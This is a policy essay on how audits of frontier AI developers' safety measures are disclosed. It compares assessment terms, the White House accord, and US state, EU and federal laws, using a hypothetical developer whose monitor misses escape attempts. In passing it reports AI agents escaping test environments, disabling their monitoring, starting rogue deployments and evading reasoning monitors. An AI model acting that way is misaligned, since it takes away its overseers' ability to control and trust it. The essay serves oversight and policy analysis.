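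These terms did not prevent METR from publishing the unfavorable conclusion that agents at leading AI companies could plausibly start rogue deployments. It may be easier to publish such a finding about an industry than about a single company, though, because no company has to answer for it alone.

### Who is assessed, and when

Companies could leave the four-company assessment at any time before they approved the use of their non-public information, and METR had agreed to let them do so silently. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn when the assessors reached a weakness in its safety measures, readers of the report would not have learned that it had taken part.

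Silent exit also makes a company's absence hard to interpret, because the company might have withdrawn, declined to take part or never been invited. Customers who would treat a withheld report as bad news can't do so if they don't know there was an assessment, so companies aren't pushed to publish. An exit clause of the kind Charnock and colleagues discuss would be much better. A company could still block the findings, but the public would learn the purpose and dates of the assessment and could see that the findings had been withheld.

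Some developers accept much more scrutiny than others. METR's list of updates from October 2025 to early November 2026 includes seven reviews or evaluations about Anthropic alone, three about OpenAI alone, and none about Google, Meta or xAI alone. (The list omits the Hugging Face investigation, which would be a fourth for OpenAI.) METR is only one of several evaluators, and five of the seven Anthropic entries are reviews of risk reports that Anthropic chose to write. The count is therefore weak evidence of which company is safest, but it suggests that public evidence is concentrated on the companies most willing to produce it.

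Voluntary disclosure can be unfair to the more open company. An outside review will usually find faults, and people who see seven reviews of one developer and none of another may conclude that the first has more problems. Charnock and colleagues point out that voluntary assessments can expose well-intentioned companies to legal and reputational risks while shielding companies that don't take part.

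Safety assessments can go out of date quickly because AI companies change their models and internal systems so often. The four-company assessment covered February 16 to March 16, and METR tentatively planned to repeat it late in the year. The Hugging Face incident happened between the two. METR had warned that the risk would probably grow substantially within months, but a warning is less informative than a new assessment.

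The incident seems to have made OpenAI more open. It hosted the investigation and also let one METR employee and one Redwood employee spend three weeks testing its monitoring of internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, and METR published an account in October. An assessment before July might have found some of these weaknesses, although nobody can say whether it would have prevented the break-in.

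### Two proposals for better terms

Brundage and colleagues think that transparency alone can't establish whether an AI developer is safe, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and most people could not interpret them. They want auditors to get deep access in confidence and then tell the public what they concluded, through a redacted report or a summary. If the company wrote it, the auditor would have to attest that it was fair.

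A short public conclusion is useful only if readers know how much work the auditor did to reach it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information the company provides and mostly examines particular AI systems. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on that information and examines more of the company. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

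The best current practice reaches only the first of these levels, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Two summaries that both report "no serious problems" could mean very different things if the audits reached different levels, so publishing the level would help readers tell them apart.

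The public would have to trust the auditor under this plan, since it would see little of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose to earn that trust through standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, limits on staff moving between audit firms and developers, and a body like the PCAOB to check the auditors. The PCAOB's experience suggests that this would help but not fully solve the problem. When the Big Four's inspection results suddenly improved in 2025, outsiders couldn't tell whether the audits or the inspectors had changed.

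To let outsiders see more of the evidence, Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators work continuously inside a developer, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. At least every three months, the evaluators would publish a detailed report with their findings, evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the company had not yet addressed. The developer could correct factual errors and redact sensitive material, but the evaluators would have the final say over the text.

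The developer would also have to publish a response listing which recommendations it would adopt, when it would adopt them, and why it rejected any others. A senior employee would be responsible for the response, and evaluators could take serious or unresolved problems to the board. None of METR's three assessments came with all of this. For example, the OpenAI investigation did not cover the planned fixes. Evaluators who stayed at the company could check whether the fixes worked.

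| | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the public reads | A standardized summary or a redacted report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Why the public should believe it | The auditor is independent, accredited and itself subject to checks | Outside experts can examine the evidence |
| What can go wrong | The auditor is lenient and nobody notices | The company redacts too much or stops cooperating |

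The two proposals are compatible. A customer deciding whether to buy an AI product probably wants a short conclusion with an assurance level, while a researcher who suspects the auditor tested the wrong thing needs the detailed report. If a company will agree to only one, the detailed report is more valuable, because someone else can summarize it.

Quarterly reports may still be too slow. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a safety leader at OpenAI, told AP in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". If a developer replaced its main internal model every six weeks, a quarterly report would cover about two models and could describe one that the company no longer used. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which would at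 least prevent a company from advertising an obsolete result.

### Whether strict terms would keep evaluators out

Developers can decline any of these terms. The more an assessment might reveal, the more reasons a company's lawyers have to advise against it. Charnock and colleagues mention the bank Capital One, which hired a security consultant to investigate a data breach. A federal court later ordered the bank to hand over the consultant's report. An AI developer that hosts evaluators for months could accumulate many such documents.

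METR's experience shows that this worry is realistic. It offered the silent exit to maintain good relationships with the companies, and all four in the report gave it access to models and information that outsiders rarely see. Perhaps one or two would have refused a contract that required them to publish everything unfavorable.

A company's willingness to give outsiders access can change quickly. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Under Amodei's proposal, the company could redact information that was commercially or security-sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to someone else, but it could not redact a finding just because it looked bad. Sam Altman of OpenAI later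 promised evaluators employee-like access too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

At least one developer has publicly accepted redaction terms much like the ones that were expected to deter developers. Companies also have their own reasons to want an assessment. OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and an evaluator who finds a weakness before it causes an incident could save a company a lot of money.

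Evaluators could reasonably accept weak terms when piloting a new kind of assessment, since a heavily redacted pilot is better than none. Those terms make less sense once several companies have taken part and know what to expect. The term that lets a company withdraw without public notice looks like the best one to drop first. Announcing each assessment when it begins would reveal no trade secrets or security weaknesses, and would make it embarrassing for a company to leave halfway through.

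### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The 308-word accord calls for four layers of safety checks at each company: internal controls on its models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to test them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

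Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but it has no legal force. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Its author, who used to negotiate national-security agreements with companies for the US government, says any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies did say they "will" meet regularly to set standards.

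The accord doesn't require anyone to publish an audit report. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the accord sets no rules for auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and assigns no government agency to check compliance. The company chooses the auditor, and the findings go to its board.

That makes the accord a form of confidential reporting, so it matters whether the people who receive the findings have the power and the motive to act on them. A board has the power, since it can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but its motive is less certain. Nuclear executives put pressure on a badly run plant because an accident there could cost all of them money, whereas much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people who have no connection with the company. The accord also has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant when private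 pressure fails.

The original accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed to deadlines when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The first two columns of this table follow the list in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), which came from the White House's statement.

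| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What the public would get |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Nothing |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Nothing |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing |
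| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Nothing |

The companies have a deadline for hiring auditors, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits. On New Year's Day, a company could truthfully announce that it had an independent safety auditor before that auditor had examined anything. Many people would probably find the announcement reassuring, though it would show only that the company had hired an auditor.

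The accord could still lead to more disclosure. If the six companies keep to the timetable, they will soon have auditors, and any of them could publish the results. If one did, and customers knew that the others had reports too, they would have some reason to ask what was in them. Silent exit deprives customers of that knowledge, and the accord restores part of it by making clear who should have been audited. Customers would still need to know when each audit had finished, and the companies have not agreed to announce that.

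### Promises that a company can take back

A company can withdraw a unilateral commitment without anyone else's agreement. Amodei's successor might decide that embedded evaluators are too expensive, or a board might end the arrangement after an embarrassing report. Even a government agency can change its policy on voluntary publication, as the FDA did with its refusal letters.

A contract would be harder to abandon than a public statement. A developer could agree to host evaluators for two years, let them publish even if it ended the agreement early, and announce the terms at the start. Charnock and colleagues want most of these terms settled before an assessment starts, including a guarantee that the developer can't block the findings. The contract would give the evaluator rights of its own, although a small nonprofit might hesitate to sue a company whose cooperation it needed.

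Customers could also make audits a condition of purchase. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, particularly for health and defense. A developer that stopped allowing audits would then lose government sales, and a government could also require it to publish the results. These conditions would have the most influence on companies that want government contracts and would not affect a developer that sold only to private customers.

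Robinson, the former OpenAI safety leader, calls the accord "no substitute for hard law". The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write the four layers into law. Until then, a company could hire an auditor, receive a worrying draft and end the contract, and the accord would not oblige it to disclose any of this publicly.

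## What frontier AI laws require to be published

Under the White House accord, a company can withhold unfavorable audit results. Laws in California, Illinois and the European Union restrict such secrecy, and New York's law will do the same from January 2027. Most of these laws require developers to describe their own safety work, but only the Illinois law requires them to publish an outside auditor's report, starting in 2028.

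Suppose that on March 1, 2028, an outside evaluator tells an AI developer called Tarnwell that its monitoring software misses a quarter of its AI agents' attempts to escape a test environment. No agent has reached the internet and nobody has been hurt. Tarnwell plans to release its next model in June, and it is large enough for every rule to apply.

### California and New York rely on the developer's account

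California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. With each new model, these developers must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of these risks, the results, and how much outsiders were involved.

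An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but legislators left that requirement out of SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence because they have much of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims.

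Tarnwell would not have to tell the public anything on March 1. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of AI. The office might read about the weakness by June, in a confidential summary written by Tarnwell. The public might read a sentence about it in the transparency report for the new model. But if Tarnwell has fixed the software by then, it could report only how well the fixed version works, and the public might never learn about the fault.

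The evaluator's warning is not a "critical safety incident", so the 15-day reporting deadline doesn't apply. Even a successful escape might not qualify, because loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

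New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator. It doesn't require an audit either, so New Yorkers would learn no more about Tarnwell's monitoring than Californians would.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers cyberattacks, weapons such as biological agents, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each of these except manipulation, it describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability. A model in the second tier for loss of control, for example, can reliably avoid detection, even when monitors read its written reasoning.

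In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not assign any of its tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, but that policy has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project.

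OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations.

That reply doesn't explain why the tiers are missing. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under its framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the result. If it made no such assessment, it may have failed to follow its framework, which the law also forbids. OpenAI's best defense is probably the wording of the framework, in which it commits to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could find out whether it assessed Astra for loss of control, but SB 53 doesn't provide for one.

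California has since sued OpenAI in a case that centers on the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, issued a subpoena on September 30 and filed the suit on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws instead of SB 53, so the case may not settle whether OpenAI had to publish the tiers.

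The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

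OpenAI says California's suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson points to the detailed technical and independent reports published since the attack. In September, OpenAI also adopted a policy of disclosing such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

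SB 53 may not have required most of the 80 incidents to be reported, since it usually doesn't cover a loss of control that hurts nobody. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but in August asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California is preparing for audits without requiring them. MLex (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom approved two bills in September. SB 813 creates a framework for organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The software industry group BSA objects that technical standards are still developing and that a separate California regime will add to the confusion. The objection would be stronger if the state had made the audits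 compulsory.

### An audit the state can't read in full

In July 2026, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, copies much of SB 53 and adds a yearly audit from January 2028.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the law, which covers the framework, transparency reports, quarterly summaries, misleading statements and redactions. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check directly whether a developer has hidden such an incident.

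The auditor also does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. If Tarnwell's framework promises monitoring that catches 95% of escape attempts, and the monitoring catches only 75%, the auditor should report that. But Tarnwell may well pass with the same monitoring if its framework promises only "appropriate monitoring".

Suppose the framework does promise 95%, and Tarnwell receives the audit report on September 1. The report must describe material deviations from the law's requirements, explain them and recommend improvements. It must also assess Tarnwell's internal controls and describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Tarnwell must publish a "high-level summary" and a redacted copy of the report by October 1, so the public would learn something about the weakness seven months after Tarnwell did.

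How much readers learned would depend on the redactions. Tarnwell may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Readers would learn a lot from "We removed a weakness in our monitoring", but "We removed cybersecurity information" could equally refer to a safeguard that works perfectly.

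The state can't settle the question by reading the original, because the law gives it only the redacted report that anyone can read online. Tarnwell must send that version to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, and if they ask for access, they still get the report "with redactions".

The attorney general can sue over an unnecessary redaction, but would first have to suspect that it hid something important. Misleading summaries are also hard to detect. Tarnwell writes the summary, and the auditor doesn't have to confirm that it is fair, although Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors do this. Misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal, but enforcers can't compare the summary with the full report.

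The auditor's work is also hard to check. Tarnwell can make the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises and forbid notes and copies, so the evidence for a conclusion might exist only in Tarnwell's files. Tarnwell can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result, but it can hire a different auditor the following year.

The law's one indirect check is the next year's auditor, who gets the unredacted versions of everything Tarnwell published and must examine whether Tarnwell followed the redaction rules. If Tarnwell had cited "cybersecurity" to hide an embarrassing but harmless passage, the new auditor could report this. But Tarnwell would also redact the new report before publishing it. It would struggle to justify removing the criticism, but again the state couldn't see whether it had.

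Risk staff at Tarnwell could also tell the state attorney general that a redaction was improper, and the law forbids developers to retaliate against risk staff who report a violation. This protection is useful, but a regulator shouldn't have to wait for an employee to take the risk.

SB 315 exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from freedom-of-information requests, although it doesn't entitle the state to receive them. Perhaps legislators expected the attorney general to get some by subpoena. Bonta's complaint about redacted replies suggests that subpoenas could be slow. Because the exemption already exists, Illinois could let officials read the full reports without making them public.

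The law doesn't require Tarnwell to fix the monitoring software or respond to the auditor's recommendations. If it fails to follow its framework or skips the audit, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of one year's sales.

From 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement identifying themselves, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone could then use the list to find companies that have not published an audit, which nobody can do under New York City's hiring law.

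### Europe tells the regulator more than the public

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. Most leading developers have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to do this, though a company can comply in other ways.

Under the Code, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office its full safety framework. It also sends a report on each model, normally before release, with its test results and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer publishes summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It can leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards. OpenAI's framework for SB 53 is also its public summary under the Code.

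If the evaluator's finding seriously undermined Tarnwell's case that its risks were acceptable, Tarnwell would have to update its report and send the new version to the AI Office, which could then read the details. Since August 2026 the office has also been able to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines. But it must protect confidential information, and the public might see one vague sentence or nothing.

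The Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for incident reports, depending on the harm. The reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

The Illinois regulator sees no more of the audit than the public does. The EU regulator sees much more, but outsiders have little information for judging whether the regulator did anything useful. A bill in Congress tries to avoid both problems.

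### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has two levels of audit. A "large" developer, which spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and took in more than $50 million, would have to hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with its own framework. This requirement is similar to the Illinois rule.

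A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization". According to the Foundation for American Innovation, this verifier would judge both whether the company's safety practices are adequate and whether the company follows them. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for frameworks, so Tarnwell could no longer pass by promising very little.

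The bill calls its standard "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill gives no formula, but expected value is one obvious way to apply it. Suppose Tarnwell's new model should bring benefits worth $20 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is

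0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

so the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails.

Nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI disaster well enough to tell 1% from 3%, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. The standard also allows a model to be more dangerous if it is more useful. With benefits of $40 billion, Tarnwell's model would pass even with a 3% chance of disaster. Its customers might get most of those benefits while other people bore most of the risk.

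The standard could still be useful, because a verifier who had to write down its estimates would give other experts something specific to criticize, if those experts could read the estimates.

### Different versions for different readers

At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate changes before the government saw it. The verifier would have to certify that the report omits nothing material. Other readers would receive less information or receive it later.

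| Reader | What the reader gets | When |
|---|---|---|
| The under secretary | The full report | At the same time as the developer |
| The US attorney general | A redacted copy, or the full report on request | Within 30 days of the developer receiving it |
| The public | A summary and a redacted report, with the redactions described and justified | Within 30 days |
| The secretary of commerce | A referral, if the danger is imminent | Within 72 hours of the verifier's decision |

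State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports, but the bill is unclear about which version they would get. One clause sends them the redacted copy, while another lets them receive the reports that verifiers send to the under secretary.

Federal and participating state officials could also challenge a redaction. The under secretary would then have 30 days to compare the redacted version with the original and decide whether the law allowed the redaction. Illinois law has no such procedure.

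Tarnwell would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to fix its monitoring software, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate. If the danger was imminent, the secretary of commerce could suspend the model. Each violation would cost up to $1 million per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, so withholding a report for 90 days could cost up to $90 million.

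The bill would also broaden incident reporting. Developers would have 72 hours to confidentially report any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not it injured someone. The public would get only anonymous annual totals. If this rule had applied in 2026, OpenAI might have had to tell the government about many of its 80 incidents soon after discovering them.

However, the bill's publication duty covers only the regular reports. If new information showed that an earlier favorable conclusion was no longer valid, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the under secretary and the developer, but the bill would not require that report to be published. If Tarnwell's verifier had filed a favorable regular report in late February, the public might not learn about the March 1 finding until late September.

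Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, likes that competing verifiers could improve their methods and could lose their licenses if their work failed. But the developer picks its verifier and may prefer a lenient one. The licensing rules partly offset this. A verifier whose approved models turned out to be unsafe could keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, so it would have a good reason to record problems in writing.

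OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. If Congress passed it, the bill would override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on frontier developers in the same areas, probably including Illinois's audit requirement.

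### Tests with unpublished rules

A June 2026 executive order promised a voluntary system for assessing AI models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. MLex reports that the administration has been criticized for keeping the details private, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release them.

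Outsiders can't tell whether the government would look at Tarnwell's monitoring software, what it would consider a failure, or whom it would inform. Security may justify hiding some test questions and results, but it is a poor reason to hide who does the testing and what a company has to do if it fails. An audit needs criteria set in advance, and outsiders can't confirm that these tests have any.

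The table shows where the March 1 finding would go under each set of rules. For the FRONTIER Act, it assumes that Tarnwell's licensed verifier made the finding and put it in a regular report that day.

| Rules | What the government learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Perhaps a confidential summary by June | Perhaps a summary with the new model in June |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |
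| Illinois, SB 315 | Perhaps a confidential summary by June, then the redacted audit report by October 1 | A summary and the redacted audit report by October 1, if the weakness breaks Tarnwell's framework |
| EU AI Act and Code | The details, once Tarnwell updates its model report | Possibly a short summary |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | The full report on March 1 | A summary and a redacted report by March 31 |
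| June 2026 executive order | Unknown | Unknown |

### How much the public should see

Developers can object that published audits would give away trade secrets. xAI made a similar argument against a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports xAI's argument that its datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public". PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that xAI also considers the law a form of compelled speech.

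The trade-secret argument is weaker against publishing audit reports than against publishing training data. A list of training data could help a rival build a better model, but knowing that Tarnwell's monitor misses a quarter of escape attempts wouldn't. The audit laws also let developers redact trade secrets. A company might still argue that a state can't force it to publish an auditor's criticism.

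Fear of lawsuits is more realistic. In his complaint against OpenAI, Bonta cites the company's own disclosures, including its report that agents had disabled their monitoring. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would have been safer saying less. But Bonta also faults OpenAI for what it did not disclose and alleges that it misled the public, so silence has legal risks too. A compulsory audit would at least expose every large developer to the same risk, instead of only the most open ones.

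Publication can also produce boilerplate, as it did when American bank regulators began publishing their orders. SB 53 and SB 315 make this worse by letting developers write their own rules and then punishing them for breaking those rules, so the safest framework legally is one full of phrases such as "where appropriate". Keeping frameworks secret wouldn't solve this, because a company could still be punished for breaking a specific promise. Minimum requirements and a verifier who judges adequacy would probably help, since the verifier could reject a vague framework.

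The main argument for wider publication is that both companies and regulators need someone to check them. Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. If Tarnwell's agents had escaped in July 2028, a published report from March would have let people ask why officials had allowed the company to continue.

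Security is the best reason to withhold Tarnwell's finding from the public until the company has fixed the software, especially since a future AI model might learn from a detailed description how to avoid the monitor. But SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act let developers redact security weaknesses without requiring them to restore the passages later. Legislators could make each security redaction expire after, say, six months, and require the developer to justify any extension to an official who can read the original.
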